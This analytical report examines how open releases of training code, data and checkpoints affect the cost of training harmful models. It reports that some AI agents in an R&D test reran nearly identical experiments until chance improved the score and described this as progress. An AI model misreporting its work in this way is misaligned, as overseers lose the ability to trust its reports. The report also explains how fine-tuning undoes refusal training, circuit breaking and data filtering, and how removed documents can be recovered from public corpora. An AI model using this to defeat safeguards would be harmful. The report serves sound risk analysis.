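| $2.00, assumed for Olmo 3 in 2025 | $32,000 | $1.6 million |
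| $3.28, Ornn, September 2026 | $52,000 | $2.6 million |
| $4.50, Nebius, October 2026 | $71,000 | $3.6 million |

A group that planned a training run at 2025 prices might have had to pay about twice as much a year later. The increase may not last, since The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. Phillips (2026) found in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that token prices and chip rental prices moved in opposite directions during 2026, so the price of using a finished model is no guide to the price of renting chips.

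Even a doubling in price makes little difference to who can train which models. It might stop a student group from training a 6.9-billion-parameter model, but not a company or criminal organisation with money to spend. At any of these prices, a run on the scale of Grok-3 would cost well over $100 million.

### Training on scattered machines

A large training run normally needs thousands of identical chips in one building, because the chips have to exchange huge amounts of data at every step. Several groups have now trained models on ordinary computers connected over the internet. People who can train this way don't have to rent such a cluster.

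The closest match to the 6.9-billion-parameter example is Pluralis-8B. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes how 330 contributors, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained this 8.6-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens in 40 days. The software split the model into seven consecutive stages, gave each contributor a copy of one, and compressed the data passing between stages about a hundredfold. Contributors who held the same stage occasionally averaged a small fraction of their weights in the background, so that slow connections did not hold up the work. Although machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, the result was close to that of an ordinary centralised run.

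The system achieved 63 per cent of the efficiency of a cluster of H100s, but processed only about 170,000 tokens a second. When Ai2 trained its 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, each H100 processed 7,700 tokens a second. Allowing for the difference in model size, the 330 contributors did about as much work as 27 H100s, which would cost roughly $100,000 to rent for 40 days. Someone planning a harmful model would find it much simpler to rent the chips than to recruit hundreds of volunteers, who might ask what the model was for.

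Larger runs over the internet have relied on much better hardware. Lidin and colleagues trained the 72-billion-parameter Covenant-72B on about 1.1 trillion tokens. By the formula, that takes about 330,000 H100-hours, or $1.3 million. Anyone could join without permission and earn rewards through a blockchain, but each participant was expected to bring at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips. Eight cost $54 an hour at Ornn's September price of $6.75 per chip. An average of 17 participants contributed to each round. They trained separately for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging heavily compressed updates, so their chips were busy almost 95 per cent of the time.

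Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, slightly above the 65.6 per cent of Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much text. This result is impressive for a project with no central cluster, but LLaMA-2 dates from 2023 and much stronger open weights were already available.

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs over the internet used about a thousandth of the computing power of the largest conventional runs. The internet runs had been growing about twentyfold a year and the conventional ones fivefold, so at those rates they would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch doubted they would, mainly because it would be hard to attract enough hardware. It thought existing networks could expand between 30 and 3,000 times. It also warned that quality falls as more machines train separately. With one common method, going from one group of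 machines to eight is like losing a third of the computing power.

This kind of training does little to lower the compute barrier for a small group that could rent 27 chips. It may matter more to a large network of people who each have some hardware and want to avoid data centres, where governments could monitor them. Epoch AI points out that it limits the effectiveness of rules that depend on training taking place in large data centres. Such a network would also rely heavily on published material. Pluralis-8B was trained on FineWeb-Edu and Covenant-72B mostly on DCLM, both web corpora that other groups had already prepared and released.

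### Efficiency gains and the moving frontier

Over longer periods, training gets cheaper because chips improve and because developers find methods that need fewer operations. Pilz and colleagues combine the two in a simple model. If *i* is the money that someone spends on computing, *f*ₕ converts it into operations and *f*ₐ converts operations into performance, then:

performance = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

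Better chips raise *f*ₕ and better methods raise *f*ₐ. Both make a given level of performance cheaper to reach, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Both also let a given budget buy more performance, which they call the performance effect. Small groups can eventually train models that only the richest companies could train a few years earlier, but by then those companies are training better ones. The companies have also raised their spending, which widens the gap further.

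Pilz and colleagues report that the price of training an image classifier to a given accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Better methods halved the computing needed for image recognition about every nine months between 2012 and 2022, and the performance per dollar of chips used for AI doubled roughly every two years. The evidence for language models was thinner. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match GPT-3 for a tenth of the price.

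Recent fully open models suggest that methods and data are still improving. Ai2's Olmo 3 32B came close to Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B on reasoning tests after training on about a sixth as much text. Since the two models are the same size, Ai2 needed roughly a sixth of the computing power for pretraining. Ai2 also reports that its largest Olmicro model, with 2.7 billion parameters, almost matched SmolLM3 3B, a slightly larger open model, after training on less than half as many tokens. A week on 128 B300 chips would cost about $200,000 at Nebius's October price. The smallest Olmicro model would cost less than $2,000 to train.

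These gains are small compared with the gap to the frontier. A Grok-3-sized run costs about 4,400 times as much as the $63,000 example. If methods kept halving the computing needed every nine months, and the computing power a dollar buys kept doubling every two years, a run with the same results would cost $63,000 in six to seven years. This is a rough estimate, because the nine-month halving comes from image recognition and may not carry over to language models. But open-weights models have recently trailed closed ones by months rather than years, so someone who wants last year's best capabilities will usually be able to download them long before they can afford to train them. Pilz and colleagues recognise this when they discuss released weights as a way around the cost of training.

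The richest developers' lead does not necessarily protect everyone else. They can use stronger models for defence, for example by finding and fixing software flaws before attackers with weaker models find them. In other fields, an attacker may need only a fixed level of capability, and a better model may not help the defender much. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a very capable protein model that still cannot find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. Once a small group can afford to train a model good enough for such an attack, the richest developers' lead does not protect against it.

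The argument that a recipe is useless without chips is also incomplete. In the model, a better recipe raises *f*ₐ, which reduces the number of chips needed. Pilz and colleagues observed in 2023 that leading companies had largely stopped publishing their methods and advances were spreading mainly through leaks, independent discovery and employees who changed jobs. A full pipeline release gives those advances to everyone at once. If a published recipe and corpus halve the tokens needed for a given result, a group with $100,000 can train a model that would otherwise have cost $200,000. That could matter to a group that wants a small, unusual model, but it would not make a frontier run affordable for such a group.

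All of this assumes that the group has enough training data. In 2023, Pilz and colleagues thought that a lack of data was not yet limiting large general-purpose models, which learn from ordinary text, but they described good data as crucial in many specialised fields.

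## How much work do published code and recipes save?

Before the final training run, developers spend a long time cleaning data, comparing mixtures of text, testing settings on small models, fixing crashes and dropping ideas that fail. A team that follows a published recipe can skip some of this work, so the recipe may be worth more than the price of the final run suggests.

### What developers spend before the final run

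Ai2's paper *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) counts 8.34 million GPU-hours for both sizes of Olmo 3. The final runs took 1.49 million, and development took the other 6.85 million, or 82 per cent. At $4 an hour, that is about $6 million for the final runs and $27 million for development. The count leaves out another 4.9 million hours on a supercomputer's AMD chips, which the team used to generate training text.

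Development took 68.5 per cent of the hours in pretraining, where the final run is huge. It took 97.5 per cent in midtraining, where the team tried many mixtures of data, and more than 91 per cent in every post-training stage. An earlier paper on the institute's models, *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025), put the impact of development at about half that of training. Morrison and colleagues restate this as half of the total, which is a larger share, but development's share has grown by either measure. They attribute the growth to the extra stages, since each has its own settings and data to choose.

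Commercial developers also seem to spend most of their research computing budgets on work other than final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs took 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024. For two Chinese companies that had just gone public, the shares were 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax. Denain and Wu had to estimate the cost of the final runs, and MiniMax's share drops to about 12 per cent if its Hailuo models are excluded.

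Denain and Wu also used these figures to look for signs of copying. A company that learns from the leaders should need fewer experiments, so final runs should take a larger share of its budget. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive. Even a clear pattern would be weak evidence about published recipes in particular, because followers also learn from rumours and by training on the output of stronger models.

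A recipe doesn't save its user the whole cost of development. If the final run costs *F*, the original developer's experiments cost *D*, and the recipe makes a fraction *s* of them unnecessary, then:

cost with the recipe = *F* + (1 − *s*) × *D*

With the Olmo 3 figures, the project would cost about $20 million if *s* were 0.5 and $9 million if it were 0.9, compared with $33 million without a recipe. These values of *s* are illustrative. The true value should be highest for someone who repeats Olmo 3 exactly, but that person could download Olmo 3 for free. It falls as the new model differs more from Olmo 3 in data, size or design.

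It does not need to fall very fast. Ettinger and colleagues developed their recipe on models with 7 billion parameters or fewer, then quickly applied it to the 32-billion-parameter model. The release also includes sample corpora of 150 billion and 10 billion tokens for experiments that need less compute, and a set of tests for distinguishing good data from bad using models too small to answer most benchmark questions.

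Developers that publish only weights often describe their methods in a paper, so the value of a full release depends on how much the code and data add to that description. Two well-known attempts to rebuild a model give some idea of how much they add.

### Rebuilding GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters. It published a paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the training text. It feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It then released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model in November.

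Two master's students at Brown University were the first to release a 1.5-billion-parameter replication of GPT-2, in August (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, *OpenGPT-2*). They had no previous experience with language models, and they valued the cloud computing at about $50,000. They gathered web pages the way OpenAI had described, and their model predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most of the standard test sets. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), who interviewed Gokaslan for *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, report that the students wanted to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same, which would make partial publication futile.

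But the students had more than OpenAI's paper to work from. They adapted the software of Grover, a fake-news generator that a University of Washington team had built to study the threat. That team had published code for building both the model and its dataset, and the students hardly had to change its settings. OpenAI's delay failed partly because another group had released most of a pipeline for a very similar model.

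Another attempt that year went less well. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich, complained that Google's training software had sprawling, overlapping documentation and poor error messages. Leahy trained a model of GPT-2's size, but warned users of the code that the model performed worse than GPT-2 for reasons Leahy could not find. Working code for a similar model could plausibly explain the difference between the two attempts, but two attempts are too few to be sure.

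The same job is now quick and cheap. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, maintains a public training kit called nanochat. He reports that in January 2026 it beat GPT-2's score on a combined measure of 22 tests after about three hours on one eight-chip machine, at a cost of roughly $73 (quoted in Willison, 2026). The original GPT-2 run cost about $43,000, so the cost fell about 600-fold in seven years. If chip performance per dollar doubled every two years, better chips would explain about an 11-fold drop, and better methods and data would have to explain the remaining factor of about 50.

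Many of those improvements came from a public contest to train a small GPT-2-style model as fast as possible. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* describes the contest as a public ledger of cumulative effort. One entry, a new training method called Muon, cut the training time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Newcomers who download the latest code get all the earlier improvements without having to understand them. The resulting model is far too weak to raise concern in 2026, and the fiftyfold gain may not carry over to large models, but the contest shows how quickly shared code can reduce training costs.

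### Reproducing DeepSeek-R1

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. It published the weights and a paper, but not the training data or training code. The paper's most striking result was that a strong base model could learn to reason this way through reinforcement learning alone, with software checking whether its final answers were right.

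Within days, a Berkeley project called TinyZero produced similar behaviour in a 3-billion-parameter model for less than $30, though it taught the model only a simple number game. Hugging Face began a larger project, Open R1, to rebuild the missing code and data. By May it had a 7-billion-parameter model that roughly matched one of DeepSeek's small models. Open R1 depended on the published weights because it got much of its training data by having R1 write out solutions.

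The closest thing to a controlled test was DAPO, a March 2025 project by ByteDance and Tsinghua University. DeepSeek had applied its reinforcement learning to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model and reported a score of 47 per cent on a difficult mathematics competition. The DAPO team started from the same base model and used the algorithm DeepSeek had described, but reached only 30 per cent. After making four changes to the method, the team reached 50 per cent in half as many training steps as DeepSeek had used. The team complained that DeepSeek's paper left out key technical details.

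With only the paper, an expert team with plenty of chips therefore got about two-thirds of the way, and it found the rest within two months. A less experienced team might have stayed at 30 per cent. The DAPO team then published its code and data, which saves other teams roughly those two months of expert work.

### Why post-training recipes may matter most

All the R1 projects were cheap because they began with a model that someone else had pretrained. DeepSeek later put the cost of R1's own post-training at $294,000. The base model had cost $5.6 million in chip time. Morrison and colleagues measured a similar imbalance in the final runs for Olmo 3.

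| Final run | H100-hours | Cost at $4 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 32B base, including a first stage of supervised training | 1,121,000 | $4.5 million |
| 32B reasoning model, remaining post-training | 97,000 | $390,000 |
| 32B ordinary assistant, remaining post-training | 7,100 | $29,000 |
| 7B reasoning model, remaining post-training | 10,000 | $40,000 |
| 7B ordinary assistant, remaining post-training | 4,200 | $17,000 |

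A person who downloads a good base model avoids the first and largest of these costs. The experiments behind the other runs cost much more than the runs themselves. Reinforcement learning for Olmo 3 took about 1.4 million GPU-hours, and more than nine-tenths of that went to development, which comes to roughly $5 million at $4 per GPU-hour. A small team could afford several of the final runs in the table but not the experiments that led to them, and a published post-training recipe lets it skip those experiments.

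The recipe also works on other developers' models. Someone who wants a harmful model has little use for a rebuilt Olmo 3 when stronger weights are free, but they can apply Ai2's post-training code to those weights. A fully open model could therefore add some risk even if it is weaker than the best weights-only models, because its recipe makes them easier to specialise.

How well a recipe transfers is less certain. Ettinger and colleagues write that the theory of post-training, especially reinforcement learning, is poorly developed, so they had to run multiple experiments to find good settings for each base model. A team that moved the recipe to a Qwen or GLM model would probably have to repeat some of those experiments. The code would still save the team effort, because it includes the improvements that made Ai2's reinforcement learning four times as fast as in its previous system.

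Published tools can greatly cut the cost of training. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* describes a 4-billion-parameter model that answers difficult questions by searching documents. Training such a model normally involves about 10 million web searches per run, and Ai2 had paid around $5,000 in search fees for each run of an earlier version. Its new software, DR-Anything, builds a private collection of pages in advance and generates the practice questions and marking criteria. In one comparison, this reduced search fees from $4,548 to $17.52. The model's average wait for results fell from 186 seconds per attempt to less than one.

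Ai2 published the weights, method, software and practice environments for a research assistant that summarises documents. It found that as few as 100 questions were enough to improve a model on a new kind of research task, and the software accepts any collection of documents. Nothing in the release is specific to harmful subjects, and such an assistant is far from a weapon. The release does save a team the skilled work of designing training tasks, but the team still has to find the documents.

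### What checkpoints save

Intermediate checkpoints let a team take over a training run partway through. For Olmo 3 32B, Ettinger and colleagues ran midtraining twice in parallel, each time with 100 billion tokens on 512 chips. The stage took about a day and a half, including tests. Each run therefore used about 18,000 chip-hours, which would cost about $74,000 at $4 per chip-hour. A team that started from the last pretraining checkpoint could replace those 100 billion tokens with its own, using about 2 per cent of the chip-hours that pretraining took.

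The checkpoint itself saves much less than this comparison suggests, because the team could start from the finished base weights instead and the result might be only somewhat worse.

Checkpoints may be more useful for finding mistakes. A team that repeats a run on new hardware can compare its partly trained model with the original checkpoint from the same step and notice a fault after a few hours. Leahy had no such checkpoints for the large GPT-2 and discovered that something was wrong only from the finished model.

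Someone who wants a model without refusals could also use a checkpoint from before the developer trained it to refuse. This saves almost no work, because many developers publish their base models anyway and removing refusals from a finished model takes little work.

### Published data in unfiltered models

In two older cases, people who wanted a less restrained model used published training data. In April 2023, researchers at Microsoft and Peking University released WizardLM, made by training Meta's LLaMA on about 70,000 instructions with answers from ChatGPT. Some of those answers were refusals or moral warnings, and WizardLM learned to imitate them. The following month, a software developer named Eric Hartford removed such answers from the public dataset and trained LLaMA on the rest using WizardLM's code. Training the resulting model, WizardLM-Uncensored, took roughly a day on four chips.

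Besides the weights, Hartford relied on the dataset, which saved collecting tens of thousands of good examples, and the code, which saved working out how to train on them. Lacking the dataset or code would not be much of an obstacle now, because some strong open models refuse almost nothing, copies of others altered to refuse less appear within days, and an open model can write any missing examples.

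GPT-4chan, from June 2022, relied on a published dataset. Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, took GPT-J, an open model from EleutherAI, and trained it on posts from 4chan's politics board, which is notorious for racist abuse. The posts came from a collection of more than 130 million that academics had published for research. Kilcher's bots then posted about 15,000 messages on the board in a day.

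The collection was separate from EleutherAI's pipeline, so Kilcher could have done the same thing if EleutherAI had kept its corpus and code secret. Today the weights of a compliant model would be enough to produce most of the effect, because a strong model can imitate a forum's style from a few examples in its prompt. Prompting with a few examples doesn't work for expert knowledge that the model never learned.

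### Tacit knowledge

A recipe leaves out much of what its developers know, such as how to tell an ordinary crash from a sign that the settings are wrong, and which results to distrust. People call this tacit knowledge because those who have it have not written it down and often couldn't. It matters even at well-equipped laboratories. During Olmo 3's post-training, preference tuning that should have taken 18 hours took several days because the cluster was unstable, and reinforcement learning was delayed by at least another day.

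Code lets people use some of this knowledge without having it themselves. For example, a line that skips damaged files works even if the user doesn't know why it is there. But if the user changes the model, the data or the hardware, the code may break in ways its developers never encountered.

AI agents could now fill part of this gap, because they can install software, read error messages and try repairs. They do best when they can easily check whether they have succeeded, according to a summary of recent tests in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. Repeating a published run is much easier to check than inventing a better recipe, because the agent can compare its results with the published scores and logs.

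Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested the harder task for Epoch AI. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 for a new post-training method that would beat a strong existing one, and gave each model 3,000 GPU-hours. The benchmark was SDPO, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Human researchers had recently published SDPO, and neither model had seen it. After adjusting for a slowdown in training, Owen and Bye credited Sol with 15 per cent of SDPO's improvement, apparently from copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

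Newer models, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, did better. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial reconstruction of SDPO, whereas Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after several bad results. Owen and Bye think that memory of the method explains most of Astra's score. But Astra is also a newer model and might have done better without that memory, so its score may overstate how much a published recipe helps.

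A fairer comparison keeps the model the same. Owen and Bye gave the text of the paper to Fable 5, which had failed without it, and it still did not match the original result. They conclude that these models still have difficulty carrying out an idea even when they are given it. This suggests that a written method helps someone who wants to misuse a model less than it seems to, and that working code helps more, because it removes the step at which the agents failed.

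The agents also misreported their work. Both Sol and Fable 5 repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, then described the result as progress. An expert can catch this by checking the experiments, but a beginner who relies on an agent probably can't, and might spend the whole budget on a model that doesn't work. Published evaluation code and reference scores would let the beginner check, so they could be more useful to a beginner than to the experts who produced them.

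Agents can also learn from other people's failures. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models to propose changes to published recipes, including those of Olmo 3 and nanochat, and then trained small models to test them. On ordinary language models, 52.5 per cent of the proposals from OpenAI's GPT-6-sol made the result worse. When it could consult records of 300 earlier experiments, that share fell to 29.6 per cent. The average improvement did not rise, but the best of every four proposals got somewhat better.

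Lin and colleagues got larger gains by using the DAPO team's algorithm to train an open 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to make such proposals. The model's average improvement was more than twice that of GPT-6-sol. Developers who publish their logs and failed experiments therefore provide material that an agent, or a model trained for the purpose, can use, whereas most papers report mainly what worked.

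Agents save labour, but computing still costs money. Testing one proposal on a model of 486 million parameters can take 45 hours on one Nvidia B200 chip. OpenRSI, which turns open training projects into tests for AI agents, lists a pretraining task based on the Marin project. Each run takes 18,432 H100-hours, which costs about $74,000 at $4 an hour. A group with a few thousand dollars could have an agent repeat a small post-training run, but could not afford a wide search for a better one.

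These limits may not last long. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that in a contest to train an image classifier quickly, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 started from a published solution and mostly shortened the training schedule, while the newer Fable made more substantial changes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are also becoming harder to measure.

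### When publishing helps attackers more than defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe wrote about publication and misuse with GPT-2 in mind, but their account applies well to pipelines. In their view, a publication helps attackers to the extent that they could use the knowledge and would not have obtained it anyway. An expert group may be able to discover the method itself, and a beginner may be unable to apply it. The people who gain most are in between, in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone" of ability.

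Who benefits depends on what the developer publishes. A scientific insight mostly helps highly capable groups that were already close to finding it. Code helps less capable groups, since experts could reconstruct it from the paper, and weights help people who can't afford to train a model. If the weights are already public, the rest of the pipeline mainly helps people who have the skill to train a model but not to develop a recipe, such as the Brown students in 2019.

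AI agents help less skilled people apply what they download, so more people can benefit from published recipes. If agents also become good at inventing methods, more of the skilled groups will be able to do without the recipes. The Epoch AI results suggest that agents are not yet good at inventing methods, so for now published recipes probably help more people than they did before agents existed.

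Defenders gain from publication too. Shevlane and Dafoe compare AI with computer security, where openness often favours defenders. A software company that learns of a flaw can usually write a patch within weeks and send it to every user. But many AI misuses exploit ordinary social habits that nobody can patch. For example, criminals have used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, and people can't simply stop trusting voices they recognise. Detection also has limits. The Grover team found that after its detector filtered out the obvious fakes, the remaining ones were harder to spot.

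Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases. They don't count benefits of openness other than security. Their conclusion probably applies less to some parts of a pipeline, such as training code, which a defender can use to study how a model came to behave badly.

They also reject a common defence of publishing, that someone else will soon release the same thing. They think a researcher should ask what decision the whole field ought to make. Kapoor and colleagues' test of marginal risk measures only what a single release changes. If every developer relies on that test, each can truthfully say that its recipe adds little to the others, even when the recipes together have made harmful training much easier.

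## If hazardous text was filtered out of training, does publishing the data undo the protection?

Published code and recipes make training cheaper, but they don't replace the text that a developer filtered out of the training data. Restoring the missing knowledge requires suitable documents as well as chips, and a full pipeline release might include those documents.

### Why filtering lasts longer than other safeguards

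A little further training undoes refusal training and unlearning, because the hazardous knowledge is still in the weights. If filtering works, the model never learned that knowledge, so an attacker needs text on the subject to train it.

The main test of this idea is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study by EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The researchers pretrained a series of 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens each. For some of the models, they first removed documents related to biological threats. To avoid handling real hazards, they used a proxy called WMDP-Bio, a set of biology exam questions and research papers. This material is harmless in itself, but someone would need to know it before attempting dangerous work.

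The filter has two stages. A program first checks each document against a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from the WMDP-Bio papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms go straight into the training corpus. A small classifier, trained on almost 200,000 labelled documents, then determines which of the rest to remove. Building and running both stages took less than 1 per cent of the computation used to train the model.

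The blocklist alone flagged 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents. For the two filtered models it studied most closely, the team removed all of these documents without using the classifier. The two models differ only in the last 50 billion tokens of training. For those tokens, the "strong" filter again used only the blocklist, while the "weak" filter also used the classifier to let harmless documents back in.

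A model can get 46 per cent of the WMDP-Bio questions right by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25 per cent by guessing. The team therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models could answer from the answer options alone. It also added a version in which the model rates each answer separately, so it can't compare them.

| Model | Multiple choice | Answers rated separately | General knowledge (MMLU) |
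|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Unfiltered, with circuit breaking | 29.5% | 29.1% | 43.6% |

When the filtered models had to rate each answer separately, they did about as well as guessing. They did better than guessing on multiple choice, so they had either kept some of the knowledge or become good at eliminating wrong answers. The last row shows circuit breaking, a post-training method that disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. On these scores alone, it looks at least as good as filtering.

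The difference appeared when the team tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on 24,453 WMDP-Bio papers twice, for a total of about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. This was close to ideal material for an attacker, because experts had written test questions from some of these papers. The model with circuit breaking soon returned to the level of the unfiltered model. The filtered models also improved, but EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* blog post describes them as still noticeably worse than the unfiltered model at the end.

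The team also trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles. This undid circuit breaking, so an attacker could defeat that safeguard without any relevant biology text. The same training did not change the filtered models' scores, which is the clearest evidence that an attacker needs the relevant text to undo filtering.

These models were weak even by 2025 standards. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half of the original WMDP-Bio questions, and tested only factual recall. EleutherAI claims that filtering resists tampering, but not that it withstands unlimited tampering. It expects that enough good data would defeat a filter, and hopes the resistance is sufficient against what it calls "data-scarce actors".

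### Finer filters and active suppression

Later experiments used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous subjects, because even small models can learn enough medicine for researchers to measure how much knowledge filtering removes. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and compared removing whole medical documents with removing only the medical words and phrases within documents.

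Removing individual tokens worked much better than removing whole documents. The largest model filtered this way predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. With whole documents removed, the fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering had a greater effect on larger models.

The factor of 7,000 measures how slowly a model learns medicine from text with the medicine removed, but a model learns much faster from medical text. Rathi and Radford tested this too, by fine-tuning their models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model. At the largest size, the token-filtered model needed 13 times as much text as a model treated with RMU, a leading unlearning method, but the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much.

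That advantage is much smaller than in Deep Ignorance, where O'Brien and colleagues also removed whole documents but reported that filtering was more than ten times as resistant to tampering as post-training methods. The two experiments differ in subject, model size and measure of success, so their results don't contradict each other, but they do show that how well filtering resists tampering varies. Rathi and Radford also found that larger models needed less fine-tuning relative to their amount of pretraining.

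In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the most medical documents from a corpus, amounting to a fifth of its tokens. After every 50 steps of ordinary training on the rest, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, making the model worse at predicting them. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed to train on before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

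| Model size | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.16 million | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.18 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 0.23 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

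At the largest model size, DETER required about 20 times as much medical text as document filtering alone, compared with three times as much at the smallest. This advantage might therefore keep growing in bigger models, though nobody has tested that.

Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that all these quantities are small and that fine-tuning eventually undid every method. The 2.09 million tokens would fill a few large textbooks. By the usual formula, training the largest model on them would take one H100 about half a minute. Document filtering used alone was undone after 100,000 tokens, the length of a short novel.

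The result differs from the 305 million tokens in the Deep Ignorance experiment partly because the two experiments measured different things. A model may quickly learn to predict the style and vocabulary of medical papers without being able to answer questions about them. Glarou and Jaggi saw signs of this when they kept fine-tuning their two largest DETER models well past the point where they matched the unfiltered model at predicting text. These models still did worse on medical questions than models with document filtering alone, though no longer worse than token-filtered ones. To find out how long its filter would last, a developer therefore needs to test the model on the tasks an attacker would want it to do.

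### The price of chips and the price of text

Compared with pretraining, the Deep Ignorance attack was tiny:

305 million ÷ 550 billion ≈ 0.00055

That is about 1/1,800 of the tokens used to train the model. The formula gives about 9 H100-hours, or $35 at $4 an hour, compared with roughly $63,000 for training the model from scratch.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, reached a similar figure from the reported running time. O'Brien and colleagues' four fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours on two H200 chips. Maiwald and colleagues infer that a single full run would take close to 10 H200-hours and cost $50. Their estimate assumes the attacker already has a suitable dataset and knows how to fine-tune a language model.

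Completely reversing the filter would cost more than the $50 Maiwald and colleagues give as the cost, because the attack did not bring the filtered models up to the level of the unfiltered one. Ten times as much training would cost only $500, but it might not be enough, because a model gains less from each further pass through the same papers. The attacker might have to find new ones.

O'Brien and colleagues similarly argue that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning already has the chips, code and skill to run several thousand more at little extra cost, so requiring more steps is not much of a barrier. They think the need for good data could be a substantial one. WMDP's creators reported spending more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and O'Brien and colleagues expect a truly hazardous dataset to be harder to make than a harmless proxy.

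Comparing $200,000 with $50 exaggerates the difference, because the $200,000 also covered the tests and subjects other than biology. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that collecting good fine-tuning data could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require significant help from experts. The WMDP-Bio papers all came from PubMed, a public database of biomedical research, so much of the cost was presumably for expert judgement about which papers mattered.

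The total cost of restoring a subject has two parts:

cost of restoring = cost of finding the right text + cost of training on it

Suppose collecting the hazardous text costs an attacker $30,000 and training on it costs $50. If a developer publishes the right text, the total falls about 600-fold, from $30,050 to $50. Publishing the training code could save the attacker some labour, but not much on a $50 run. The documents are therefore the only part of the pipeline that makes a large difference to this attacker. The $30,000 is illustrative, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that nobody knows how the effort spent on such a dataset affects what a model learns from it. A carelessly assembled dataset might work nearly as well as a careful one.

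The argument also fails when the text is easy to find. An attacker who wanted to restore general medical knowledge could use almost any medical library. The argument applies best to narrow technical subjects where a beginner would not know which documents to choose. States and other groups with their own specialists can choose the documents themselves.

Attackers can also get around a filter by using other open models. If an equally capable model was trained without the filter, an attacker has no reason to retrain the filtered one on the missing text. Even a weaker unfiltered model might be able to write some of that text. Filtering therefore adds the most protection when the filtered model is more capable than any unfiltered model people can download, and it would add more if the other leading developers filtered too.

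### What the Deep Ignorance team released

O'Brien and colleagues published their filtering code and a large set of models, but out of caution they did not release what they call "our dataset of filtered pretraining data". However, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* collection on Hugging Face contains both original training mixes, of 410 million and 89 million documents, which EleutherAI labels as not filtered. The removed documents are therefore already public in these mixes. The team withheld only the separate collection that would have shown which documents were removed.

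The release did little or no harm. The subject was a harmless proxy, which EleutherAI says is why it could be so open. The models were also weaker than others already available. Because the team published the unfiltered model too, nobody needs to put the knowledge back into a filtered one. The main source of text was DCLM, a web corpus that had long been public, according to EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* page. But if a developer took the same approach with truly hazardous documents, withholding them from training would give little protection.

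The reason is simple arithmetic with sets:

removed documents = source corpus − filtered corpus

Whether the withheld text stays secret depends on what else is available. Anyone who has the source corpus can identify the text that was removed by comparing it with the filtered corpus, or by running the filter again if they have it.

| What outsiders have | Can they identify the removed documents? |
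|---|---|
| Filtered corpus, with a private source | No, although they may find similar text elsewhere |
| Filtered corpus, with a public source | Yes |
| Public source and the filter | Yes |
| Public source, with the filter and filtered corpus both private | Only roughly, by making a filter of their own |

Developers of fully open models tend to be in the second or third position, because they build their corpora largely from public web text and publish their processing code. Keeping the safety filter private helps only if they also withhold the filtered corpus or change the source text enough to hide what is missing.

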